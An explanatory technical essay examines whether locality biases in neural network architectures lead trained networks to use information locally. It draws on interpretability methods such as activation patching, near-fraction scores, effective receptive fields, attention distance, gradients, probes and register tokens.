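# Do built-in locality biases make neural networks use information locally?

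## Local wiring and local use of information

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which uses weights learned in training to turn one array of numbers into another. In networks that process images, mazes or three-dimensional scenes, each group of numbers usually corresponds to the same site in every layer, such as a patch of the image, a cell of the maze or an object in the room. The group of numbers that a layer holds for a site is called the site's activation, and the activations between input and output are called hidden activations.

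Designers often build neural networks so that a site combines more easily with its neighbours than with distant sites. This is called a locality bias. It can help a network learn from fewer examples, because adjacent pixels tend to belong to the same thing, and leaving out distant connections saves computation. But a locality bias is a property of the network's wiring, and it does not by itself show that the trained network uses information locally. Local use would mean, for example, that a change to one object in a room mainly affects how the model treats the objects around it.

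One more piece of wiring matters for what follows. Most modern networks have residual connections, which add a layer's result to the activation that the layer started from instead of overwriting it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step for a transformer, the family of networks built around attention, in a simplified form that amounts to this:

new activation = old activation + attention term + per-site term

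Only the attention term carries information between sites. The per-site term comes from a small network that processes each site separately, and the old activation carries over unchanged. A disturbance at one site therefore tends to persist there through later layers, even if it never spreads to other sites.

### How a layer favours nearby sites

A convolution computes the new value at each site from only a small window around it. With a 3 × 3 window on an image, each pixel's new value is a weighted sum of nine old values, and the layer uses the same nine weights everywhere. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) treats locality and weight sharing as constraints hard-coded in the architecture, so training cannot loosen them.

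In its plain form, attention does not depend on the distance between sites. For every pair of sites, the layer computes a score from their activations. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one for each receiving site, and uses them to give that site a weighted average of what all the sites supply.

The simplest way to make attention local is to restrict it to fixed regions. *Swin Transformer* (2021) introduced an image network that divides the picture into non-overlapping square windows and computes attention only within each one, because attention between all pairs of patches takes too much computation on large images. These windows only roughly reflect distance, since within a layer two patches in opposite corners of a window can exchange information but two patches that touch across a window border cannot. The next layer shifts the windows, which links patches that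 the previous layer kept apart. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, relates these windows to the sliding windows over text in language models such as Mistral.

A gentler method leaves all connections open and adds information about position. In the ConViT network, a layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has a centre and a strength α. The positional weight of a patch falls off as exp(−αd²), where d is its distance from the centre. At α = 1, a patch one step from the centre gets 37% of the central weight and a patch three steps away gets about 0.01%. At α = 0.1, the same two patches get 90% and 41%. Training can change the centre, the strength and a gate that mixes the positional weights with ordinary weights based on content. The positional share starts at about 73%, and each head can move towards plain attention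 during training.

A model can also use distances without a built-in preference for short ones. Chen, Guhur and colleagues (2022), in *Language Conditioned Spatial Relation Reasoning for 3D Object Grounding*, built a model that finds the object a sentence refers to in a 3D scan of a room. For each pair of objects, its attention layer receives five numbers, which are the distance between them and the sines and cosines of two angles. The model computes a coefficient for each number from the sentence and the object. A negative coefficient on distance would help it find "the backpack closest to the piano", and a positive one would help with "farthest". Some earlier systems used a graph that connected each object only to its nearest neighbours, and Chen and colleagues note that this makes relations like "farthest" hard to infer.

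The locality bias in these designs can be hard or soft. A hard bias, such as a convolution, an attention window or a nearest-neighbour graph, prevents distant connections within a layer. A soft bias only gives the layer distances or lowers the weight of distant positions, and training may override it. One network can contain both. *Move to Understand a 3D Scene* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MTU3D, a navigation model for robots and simulated agents that restricts one attention step to the region around each object and gives another step the objects' coordinates.

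Designers mostly judge such features by accuracy, and the results are good. d'Ascoli and colleagues' network outperformed a comparable transformer without the convolutional start, and the bias helped most when data were scarce. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal*, the Swin design matched or beat both convolutional networks and plain transformers without the huge pretraining sets that the plain transformers needed. These accuracy scores show that the bias helped the networks learn, but they don't show where information travels in the trained networks.

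### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model has to pick out the mug next to the lamp in a room with 20 objects and a door at the far end. People who call the model "local" could mean several things.

They could mean that the mug's site cannot receive information from the door, which anyone can check by reading the architecture, without running the model. They could mean that the mug's site gives most of its attention weight to nearby objects. This is structural locality, a term that also covers gradients, the rates at which an infinitesimal change at one site alters another. They could mean that the mug's activation holds no information about the door, which a researcher can check by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activation whether the door is open. Or they could mean that changing the door's activation has little effect on the mug's activation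 and the model's answer, while changing the lamp's has a substantial effect. A model has causal locality if the effects of actual interventions concentrate on nearby sites in this way.

A site's attention weight doesn't determine how much it contributes to another site, and neither quantity determines whether later layers use that contribution. An attention layer multiplies each weight by the content that the other site supplies. Suppose a mug's site gives a distant door a weight of .05 and nearby objects a combined weight of .95. If the door's content has size 40 and the nearby objects' content has size 1, the door contributes 2 units and the nearby objects contribute less than 1. Even a large contribution may have no effect if no later layer uses it.

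Decoding has the same weakness. Zhao warns that a probe can pick up a concept that the model never uses. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that change a language model's behaviour when researchers add them to its activations, even though the logit lens, a standard decoding method, cannot read the corresponding answer there. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes observational techniques, which read the internal state to show what the model represents, from interventional ones, which modify that state to show what the model uses.

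### Three interventions on one scene

Input corruption is the least precise intervention. The experimenter damages or deletes the lamp's features before the run, then compares the other 19 objects' activations, or the final answer, with those of an undamaged run. The difference reflects the combined effect of every layer up to the point of measurement, so it does not show at which layer the damage spread.

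Activation patching tests how a network uses information at a chosen depth. The experimenter leaves the input intact, runs the model as far as, say, layer 3, replaces or disturbs the lamp's hidden activation there, and lets the run continue. The replacement may come from a run on a different scene, or it may be the old activation plus random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the first method because it changes some features and holds the others steady. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, used noise for their experiments on puzzle-solving networks.

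Recovery patching runs in the other direction. The experimenter first corrupts the input, so that the model's answer gets worse, and then puts one clean activation back. Zhao gives a normalised score for what returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the mug scores 8 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 5 when the lamp's clean activation is restored, recovery is (5 − 2)/(8 − 2), or one half. To learn about locality, the experimenter compares recovery at objects near the restored one with recovery at objects far from it.

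Heimersheim and Nanda show that disturbing a site in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run can lead to different conclusions about whether the site matters. Suppose the answer needs two sites, and the corruption has damaged both. Restoring one achieves nothing because the other is still damaged, yet disturbing either one in a clean run ruins the answer. If instead either site is enough on its own, disturbing one has no effect, but restoring one when both are damaged brings the answer back. Restoring therefore tests whether a site is sufficient, while disturbing tests whether it is necessary. If a recovery experiment finds no effect, the computation may need several sites at once.

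*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes a related point algebraically for a simplified, single-block network. The effect of inserting a component's value from another run depends on the difference between the two values, whereas the effect of deleting the component depends on the value itself. If the component's value is 10 in one run and 10.1 in the other, insertion changes it by 0.1 and deletion changes it by 10.

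Depth is a further complication because, by layer 3, the lamp's activation already includes information from other objects, gathered in the first two layers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a clean activation from a late layer includes the clean results of everything upstream. Restoring the lamp's activation at layer 3 may therefore also restore information that came from the door.

### The near fraction

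Comparing experiments requires a number for how local an effect is. Miyanishi and Morimura disturb one site and measure how far the activation vector at each site moves, calculated as the length of the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed vectors. The near fraction is the share of the total movement that occurs inside a neighbourhood chosen beforehand.

Suppose the lamp has 5 neighbours among the 19 other objects. The experimenter disturbs the lamp, and the other objects move by 10 units in total. The neighbours account for 4 of those units, so the near fraction is 4/10 = .40. This needs to be compared with the geometry-matched baseline, which is the neighbours' share of the movement if distance made no difference. Here the baseline is 5/19 = .26, so the near fraction is above it.

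The sum so far excludes the lamp's own movement. If the lamp moves 5 units and we count it as a near object, the near fraction becomes 9/15 = .60 and the baseline becomes 6/20 = .30. The margin over the baseline grows from .14 to .30, although nothing about the other 19 objects has changed.

The problem is worse if the 10 units spread evenly over the 19 objects, so that the network has no preference for near ones. The neighbours then receive 2.6 units. The score equals the baseline when the lamp is excluded, but including the lamp raises it to 7.6/15 = .51 against a baseline of .30, which looks like strong locality. Residual connections carry a disturbance forward at its own site, so we should expect a large movement at the source, and a near fraction is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes the source. Miyanishi and Morimura's Sudoku figures use both conventions. Their main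 baseline of .111 is 9 cells out of 81, counting the source cell as part of its 3 × 3 box. A separate comparison of cell pairs excludes the source, so its baseline is 8 out of 80, or .100.

Scores from different tasks also cannot be compared without their baselines. For one of the networks in that study, the baseline is .026 in mazes, where the neighbourhood extends one step along the path, and .384 in ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles where the neighbourhood covers a whole connected object. A near fraction of .38 would be almost fifteen times the baseline in mazes, but in ARC-AGI it would be no sign of locality because it is about equal to the baseline.

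The near fraction also depends on how the neighbourhood is defined. A Sudoku cell constrains its row and column as well as its box, so if only the box counts as near, an effect on the rest of the row counts as distant. Because the near fraction is a share, it doesn't measure the size of an effect, and a disturbance that has almost no effect anywhere can still score .40.

### The question in exact form

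We can measure causal locality by disturbing one site in a trained network and comparing the near fraction with its baseline. If a locality bias is sufficient for causal locality, networks with the bias should score above the baseline whatever they learned. If the bias is necessary, networks without it should stay at the baseline.

There is some reason to doubt that a built-in locality bias is necessary, at least for attention. d'Ascoli and colleagues cite earlier work by Cordonnier and others, in which attention layers that received relative positions developed convolution-like patterns during training on small images. Those layers did have a soft bias as defined here, because they had access to the offsets between patches. But d'Ascoli and colleagues also report that training encourages local attention in plain image transformers, which have no such layers. Both findings concern structural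 locality, and neither shows where the effects of an intervention go.

The answer may also change with depth. A hard bias guarantees that a single layer uses information locally, because a 3 × 3 convolution cannot pass an effect beyond the adjacent pixels. The same bias does not guarantee this across ten layers, and a soft bias does not guarantee it even for one.

One position is that wiring a network to combine nearby things is enough to make it use them locally. Another is that local use depends on the training data, so a network learns to rely on nearby information when that helps with the task, whatever its wiring. Miyanishi and Morimura suggest that a spatial bias matters only when combined with particular dynamics, such as the repeated application of one small module. Their evidence is that recursive puzzle solvers showed causal locality, whereas in the encoder of MTU3D, attention favoured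 nearby objects but recovery patching stayed near the baseline.

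## Theory: what the wiring alone implies as layers are stacked

We can settle part of this disagreement with arithmetic, without training a network. Which sites each layer connects determines how far a disturbance could travel through the stack. If we also assume weights for those connections, we can calculate where most of the disturbance would go.

### How far a disturbance can travel

After one convolution of width k, a site's value depends on k sites. Each further layer adds k − 1 more, half of them on each side, so after L layers the value depends on at most this many sites:

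theoretical reach = 1 + L(k − 1)

With k = 3 on a line of sites, the reach is 3 sites after one layer, 9 after four and 49 after 24. For an image, the reach is a square, and the formula gives the length of its side. A graph that links each object to its nearest neighbours has a similar limit, because a disturbance can cross at most one link per layer.

Many language models use attention windows that cover only the current token (a word or word fragment) and the ones just before it. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, show that if the window holds W tokens, L layers can carry information across at most L(W − 1) positions. They describe this as a statement about possible dependence and leave it to experiments to determine whether a model passes on anything useful this way.

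A hard locality bias guarantees the limit given by the formula only if no other part of the network connects distant sites. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread, can connect them. If a layer calculates those statistics over a whole sequence, its output at each position depends on every other position. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) tested this on a labelling task with a known best possible accuracy. A network whose convolutions reached only 9 positions scored .967, which is .009 below the best possible score using the whole sequence and far above the best possible using 9 positions. The useful global information in that task was mostly the proportion of each class in the sequence, a single number that such statistics can easily carry. Normalising each position separately does not pass information between positions.

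### Why most of the influence stays near the source

Suppose we have a line of 101 sites, and each layer replaces every site's value with the plain average of that value and those of its two neighbours. If we disturb the middle site, the entire effect after one layer lies within one step of it.

After four layers, the disturbance could have taken any of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 equally weighted paths, because in each layer it can move left, stay or move right. Nineteen of these paths end at the source, 16 at each of its neighbours, 10 at each site two steps away, 4 at each site three steps away, and 1 at each site four steps away. The share of paths that end within one step of the source is (19 + 16 + 16)/81 = 51/81 ≈ .63.

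After 24 layers the share is about .29, still almost ten times the baseline of 3/101, or about .03. Leaving out the source lowers the shares to .52 after four layers and .21 after 24, against a baseline of .02. In this idealised network the share would take roughly two thousand layers to come close to the baseline, because the disturbance moves along the line by at most one position per layer.

After 24 layers, a site 24 steps from the source is within reach, but it gets very little because only one path in about 282 billion leads there. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of path counting to distinguish the theoretical receptive field, which is the reach, from the effective receptive field, which contains only the pixels with a non-negligible influence. However, *What are the Receptive, Effective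 Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) both apply "effective" to everything within reach.

Luo and colleagues treat the path of a disturbance as a random walk. The distance covered is the sum of one small step per layer, and sums of many independent steps approach a bell curve. For n layers of uniform width-k averaging, the standard deviation of that curve is

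√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With k = 3 and n = 24, this gives a spread of 4, so about 95% of the influence lies within 8 steps of the source. Doubling the depth doubles the reach but multiplies the spread by only 1.4, because leftward and rightward steps partly cancel. The effective field therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the theoretical one as the network gets deeper.

The exact derivation requires a linear network with the same non-negative weights in every layer. Luo and colleagues extend it to random weights by tracking the variance of the gradients, and to a common nonlinearity by assuming its slopes are independent of the weights. When they measured untrained networks of different depths, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted square root. They also found that residual (skip) connections make the effective field smaller, while shrinking the image between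 layers or spacing out the convolution's inputs makes it larger.

In a linear network, the gradient at a pixel gives the exact effect of changing that pixel by one unit. This no longer holds in a nonlinear network, so an effective receptive field measured from gradients in a real network is evidence of structural locality but not, by itself, of causal locality.

### Why a weak soft bias can disappear

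A soft bias behaves differently because a disturbance can reach distant objects in a single layer. Suppose a room has 25 objects and the lamp belongs to a block of 9, so the baseline is 9/25 = .36. In each layer, an object spreads one eighth of its attention weight evenly over its own block and seven eighths evenly over all 25 objects. The near share for one layer is then .125 + .875 × .36 = .44, a modest preference for nearby objects.

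We can follow the lamp's influence through the stack. In each layer, an eighth of what is in the block is certain to stay there, and the rest scatters over the room without regard to distance. The excess over the baseline therefore shrinks in every layer by the factor

(.44 − .36)/(1 − .36) = .125

After L layers the near share is .36 + .64 × .125^L. It is .37 after two layers and .36 after four, which is indistinguishable from the baseline. Stacking layers therefore removes almost all of the extra weight that each layer gives to nearby objects.

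Residual connections slow the loss of locality. If half of each layer's output comes from the old activation and half from attention, the factor becomes (1 + .125)/2 = .5625, and the share after four layers is .42. Much of the margin over the baseline is the lamp's own activation, which the residual connection carries forward. Excluding the lamp, the share is .36, against a baseline of 8/24 = .33.

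| Illustration | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 24 layers | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width-3 averaging, source counted | 1.00 | .78 | .63 | .29 | .03 |
| Soft bias, source counted | .44 | .37 | .36 | .36 | .36 |
| Soft bias, half residual, source counted | .72 | .56 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Soft bias, half residual, source left out | .41 | .39 | .36 | .33 | .33 |

These are illustrations, not models of any real system. They assume linear layers, fixed weights that are the same in every layer and for every input, no per-site networks and no training. The numbers also depend heavily on the strength of the bias and of the residual connection. With a near share of .90 per layer and no residual connection, the share would be .68 after four layers and .37 after 24. With the original weak bias and a residual connection that supplies 90% of each layer's output, the share after four layers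 would be .80 with the lamp and .40 without it. The .40 is almost the same as for a single attention layer, because each layer adds so little attention that most of what leaves the lamp makes only one jump.

This kind of dilution is one possible explanation for the mismatch between attention and recovery in MTU3D's encoder, though recovery also depends on how later layers use the restored information.

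### Stacked attention windows

In 2025 Guangxuan Xiao applied the same reasoning to language models with attention windows, arguing that stacking windowed layers extends their range far less than the formula for theoretical reach suggests. According to the summary on MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the effective range is proportional to the window size W, regardless of depth. The reading notes *what i've been reading* (2025) give the two-part derivation.

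The first part leaves out residual connections and assumes that each token attends equally to every position in its window. Under these assumptions, influence moves a random distance of 0 to W − 1 positions in each layer, and the standard deviation of the total distance after L layers is about 0.29W√L. This is Luo and colleagues' formula with W in place of k. The notes use twice the standard deviation, 0.58W√L, as the effective range.

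That step is valid for windows centred on a site, where hops in opposite directions cancel. It fails for windows that only extend backward. Every hop then goes the same way, so the average distance grows by half a window per layer. With W = 100 and 10 layers, the average distance is 495 positions and the spread is about 91. The notes' formula gives an effective range of 183, but almost none of the influence comes from tokens that close. The square root describes the width of the band of influential tokens, whose distance grows in proportion to depth.

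The second part adds residual connections. A share α of each layer's output comes from the old activation and 1 − α from attention. Covering a distance d takes at least d/W hops, each of which multiplies the influence by 1 − α, so the notes bound the influence by a constant times (1 − α)^(d/W). At α = .95, this factor falls to 1% at about 1.5 windows, and adding layers does not appear to extend this horizon. *LT2* (2026), a paper on transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, reaches the same figure and describes the horizon as independent of depth.

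This bound leaves out the number of paths. In a network with 32 layers, two hops can occur in any of 496 pairs of layers. Each pair contributes .05 × .05 = .0025 before counting the residual steps, but the 496 pairs together carry about 27% of the total influence. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) includes this count in an exact formula for untrained transformers, but the formula covers attention to all earlier tokens, not windows. If we apply the same count to attention spread evenly within windows, at α = .95, about 1% of the influence comes from beyond 1.5 windows after 8 layers, and about 17% after 32.

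So depth extends the range, but slowly. At α = .95, each layer moves the average source of influence back by only a fortieth of a window, or .8 of a window after 32 layers, while the theoretical reach at that depth is almost 32 windows. For strong residual connections, the claim that depth makes no difference is therefore wrong, but Xiao's practical warning that the formula for reach greatly overstates what such a network is likely to use still holds.

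*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that at first seems to contradict Xiao's. In attention networks without residual connections, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the influence on every token comes entirely from the first token in the limit of infinite depth. This also holds for sliding windows, although smaller windows slow the process. It happens because of the one-way movement just described, in which influence keeps moving back until it reaches the first token, which can attend only to itself.

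They then gave each layer an explicit preference for nearby tokens, with a penalty that multiplies the weight by e^(−m) for every step of distance. Across t layers, the influence of a token x steps back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

(number of ways to divide x steps among the layers) × e^(−mx)

The first term grows with distance and the second shrinks, so their product peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). At m = 1, each step of distance cuts the weight in a single layer to 37% of its previous value, so each layer gives the closest token the most weight. But the network as a whole is most sensitive to tokens about 2 positions back at t = 4 and 14 positions back at t = 24.

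In large trained models, the first token does not end up with all the influence, a discrepancy that Wu and colleagues left as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute it to residual connections, which keep each token's information at its own position and so favour recent tokens. In their model, the outcome at unlimited depth depends on the amount of attention mixing summed over all layers. If that sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence. If it grows without limit, as it does when attention has a constant share in every layer, however small, the first token still ends up with all the influence.

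Herasimchyk and colleagues checked the model against the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of language models and datasets. They scored each prediction by how far its distribution of influence would have to shift to match the measured one. The average error was .62 for the theory without residual connections and .09 for theirs. This strongly supports multiplying the layers together in this way to calculate the path of influence in a trained model. But the calculation used attention patterns and mixing strengths taken from the trained models, so it doesn't show that we can predict that path from the wiring alone.

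### Whether rotary encoding favours nearby tokens

The calculations so far assume that the soft bias favours short distances, which is doubtful for rotary position encoding (RoPE), one of the most widely used designs.

An attention score measures how well a query vector from the receiving token aligns with a key vector from the token that supplies information. RoPE divides both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian.

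Su et al. argued that RoPE's attention scores tend to fall with distance once the model adds up all the pairs of dimensions, but a single pair's contribution oscillates. If a query and a key start out aligned, the fastest pair contributes cos(d) at distance d, which is .54 for an adjacent token, −.99 at three tokens and .96 at six. Adding slower pairs smooths the curve, but its shape still depends on the query and key vectors.

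Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, showed that whether RoPE's attention scores fall with distance depends on the query and the key. If every entry of both is the same number, scores tend to fall with distance. If the entries are independent draws from a bell curve, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key gives the highest attention weight at exactly that distance. A model can therefore use RoPE to attend to the previous token or to one a hundred steps back.

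They found the first of these patterns in Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google. Some of its heads use the fastest rotations to attend almost entirely to the previous or current token. Most rely on the slow rotations, which change little with distance.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement without restoring the general claim. *ID-Align* (2025) notes that Su and others proved only that an upper limit on the score falls with distance, and that this limit is loose, so the score itself need not fall. Wu and colleagues did prove a decay, but only for a single slow rotation, with queries and keys that start nearly aligned and sequences short enough that the rotation never exceeds half a circle. The decay is also weak. Its exponent grows with the square of the total rotation, which is the distance times the angle per token. At 0.0001 radians per token and a distance of 1,000, the weight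 would drop by only about 1% if the unknown constant in their formula were 1. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) concludes that the tendency Su and others described does not guarantee lower scores at greater distances for any particular query, key or head.

Training can also weaken any preference for short distances that the rotations supply. In a controlled experiment, *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) trained models with and without RoPE to retrieve information from varying distances. The models with RoPE learned to give little weight to the numbers that RoPE rotates fastest, and removing those numbers barely affected performance. RoPE is therefore a soft bias only in that it supplies distances, and whether a head prefers short ones depends on the queries and keys it learns.

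### What the weights decide

A hard bias limits how far information can travel, unless another operation bypasses it. A weak soft bias can become negligible within a few layers. Neither result shows how a trained network uses the paths that remain open, because both calculations fix the weights in advance.

Uniform averaging is close to the worst case for dilution. If one head in each layer puts all its weight on the oldest token in its window and copies that token's content, information can cross the full L(W − 1) positions without loss. Gemma's previous-token heads show that training can produce attention almost that sharp, though only over a distance of one position. Learned weights can also reduce the range. If every width-3 convolution in a stack learns zero weights for both neighbours, no information moves between positions, however many layers there are.

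Luo and colleagues found that training widened a network's effective field without changing its wiring. They trained a residual network with a theoretical field 505 pixels across to label the parts of street scenes. Its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 afterwards, but most of the theoretical field still had little influence.

DeLise and Cromelin tested five trained language models under the same restriction, limiting their memory to the latest 512 positions and asking for a secret code from earlier in the text. Once the code had left the memory, a model could retrieve it only if later positions had picked up the information and relayed it. With four possible answers per question, guessing would score 25%. When the code was just out of range, Muse Glimmer scored 100%, Mistral 7B 97% and Llama 3.1 8B 82%, while two Qwen models scored 47% and 32%.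 In a version with a longer introduction to the code, Glimmer and Mistral scored 96% and 89% with the code ten positions past the boundary, and the Qwen models were near chance.

Those distances are tiny compared with the window, so the scores don't show how far a relay could extend. They do show that models vary widely in how much information they carry along an open path, from almost none to almost all. The two best models were also the only two whose published designs include sliding windows, which suggests that models learn to relay information when trained with a window. But the five models also differ in size, depth and training data, and DeLise and Cromelin treat the link as a hypothesis to test.

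## Attention maps, gradients and probes

To find out which open paths a trained network uses, researchers usually begin by recording its attention weights, gradients and activations during an ordinary run. These are easy to collect because nobody has to alter the network, but for the same reason they can at best suggest what would happen if the information at a site were different.

### How far attention reaches

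*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and gives each one a token, as a language model does with words. It also introduced a measure called attention distance. For one head and one receiving patch, this is the average distance to all the patches, weighted by attention:

attention distance = sum of (attention weight × distance in pixels)

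Suppose a patch gives 50% of its weight to itself, 30% to a neighbour 16 pixels away and 20% to a patch 160 pixels away. Its attention distance is the weighted average, 0 + 4.8 + 32 = 36.8 pixels. A head that attended only to patches about 37 pixels away would score about the same, so the average doesn't show how the weight is spread. The score also needs a baseline. In an image 224 pixels wide, cut into 16-pixel patches, a head whose weights did not depend on distance would score about 116 pixels.

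Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged this measure over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended nearby and others attended across the whole picture. In the highest layers, all heads attended broadly. When the larger transformers were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million pictures, rather than on a far bigger collection, their early layers did not learn to attend locally, and they were much less accurate. So local attention can develop without a built-in preference for short distances, given enough data.

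Like attention weights, attention distance leaves out the content that each patch supplies. It also leaves out the residual path, which carries activations from one layer to the next. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of the activation carried over with the size of what each layer adds. For image patches in the second half of the vision transformer, the carried-over part was much larger. Heads in those layers attend across the image, but they add little relative to what each patch already holds.

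More than one set of attention weights may produce the same output from a head. Suppose a neighbour supplies the value 2 and two distant sites supply 1 and 3. The output is 2 whether the weights are .8 on the neighbour and .1 on each distant site, or .2 on the neighbour and .4 on each distant site. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such alternatives generally exist once the number of tokens in a text sufficiently exceeds the number of entries in each of the head's content vectors, which was 64 in the model they studied. The actual weights still affect the result of an intervention. If they stay fixed and the neighbour's value rises by 1, the output rises by .8 in the first case and by .2 in the second.

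### What a gradient adds

A gradient accounts for both the content and the residual path because it follows the whole computation. It is also the closest readout to an intervention, since it describes how one site responds to a change at another. A table of gradients between sites is called a Jacobian.

Raghu and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly the centre of each layer depended on each part of the input image. In ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections, the effective receptive fields were small and grew gradually with depth. In vision transformers they were larger from the start and became much more global about halfway through, but kept a strong peak at the patch itself. This peak was far weaker in the output of the attention step, before the network added the old activation. As with the near fraction, the result therefore depends on whether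 the source site is counted.

*Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) also found this peak. It found that the receptive fields of a larger and a smaller vision transformer did not differ before training, but the larger model's field was wider afterward, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Brunner and colleagues applied gradients to BERT, a 12-layer language model in which every word can attend to every other. For each hidden activation, they calculated each input token's share of the total gradient. The median share of the token at the same position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would have been about 1.7%. Among the other tokens, the closest neighbours contributed most at every depth, although the share from distant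 ones grew in later layers. BERT learned this bias toward nearby words from its training text.

The same activations look much less mixed when examined with a probe. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover each input token from its last-layer activation, then looked for the closest match in the sentence. This identified 93% of the tokens. A token can therefore be easy to recognise even when it accounts for about a tenth of the gradient, because the gradient measures how sensitive an activation is to the token, not whether the activation still identifies it.

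A gradient's main weakness is that it holds only for tiny changes. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − 3) and x is currently 1. The gradient is zero because a tiny change in x leaves the output at zero, but replacing x with 5 raises the output to 2. A gradient can also overestimate an effect. If a unit computes min(1, 10x) and x is .05, the gradient is 10, which suggests that adding 5 to x would raise the output by 50, when it would actually raise it by .5. Activation patching can make changes of this size, so a Jacobian can't replace it, whether the network solves puzzles or processes images.

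### Patches that store information about the whole picture

A near fraction measures where an effect occurs, but in large vision transformers the activation at that location does not always describe the corresponding part of the scene.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2, a family of image networks that Meta trained without labels. In the largest one, about 2% of the patch tokens had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

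Probes suggested that these high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information. A linear probe identified the position of an ordinary patch 41.7% of the time and that of a high-norm patch 22.8% of the time. But high-norm tokens were much more useful for classifying the whole image. A classifier given a single high-norm token identified the aircraft model in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store global information.

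To fix this, they trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch, and the high-norm patches disappeared. Registers also make distance less meaningful, because any two patches can exchange information in two steps by going through a register. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) deliberately uses registers to pass information between images in a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from them.

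The storage location isn't tied to the patch's content. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than ten neurons appeared to drive the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. Copying those neurons' strongest activation to a chosen patch, and setting their activation to zero elsewhere, moved the high-norm token to that patch. The same method could move it to an extra token outside the picture. Switching the neurons off everywhere cut classification accuracy by about 20%, so the network relies on them.

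*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the classification test on more networks, taking the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each. The gap was large in three networks with unrestricted attention and small in Swin, which restricts attention to windows. It was reversed in PVT, which shrinks the image between stages.

| Network | Accuracy from an ordinary token | Accuracy from a high-norm token |
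|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The small DINOv2 network has no real outliers, which explains its small gap. The Swin result fits the idea that a hard locality bias discourages this kind of storage, but the networks also differ in training and structure. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that a patch can receive a lot of attention without having a high norm, so the two signs of global storage do not always occur together.

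Registers make attention maps look cleaner, but they don't make them more faithful. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied the class token, an extra token whose final activation represents the whole picture. In the last layer, they let it receive information only from patches or only from registers. In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the patches alone nearly reproduced the normal pattern of similarities between pictures. In the two larger ones they did not, and in the largest the registers alone came closer than the patches did. A clean map of attention to patches therefore shows little about how the last layer of such a model forms its output. The patches may still have supplied the registers' information in earlier layers.

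In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found a related mismatch when they scored each patch by its similarity to the class token. A vision transformer's highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the main object in only 42.7% of pictures, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Adding registers did not help. When Shi and colleagues blanked out the highest-scoring half of each picture, accuracy did not fall, so the network did not need the content of those patches. But the blanked positions kept their tokens, which the network could still use for storage.

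The same study also trained a small vision transformer with attention windows in every layer. This hard bias made the readout more local. The highest-scoring patch fell inside the box in 59.8% of pictures instead of 50.1%, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%.

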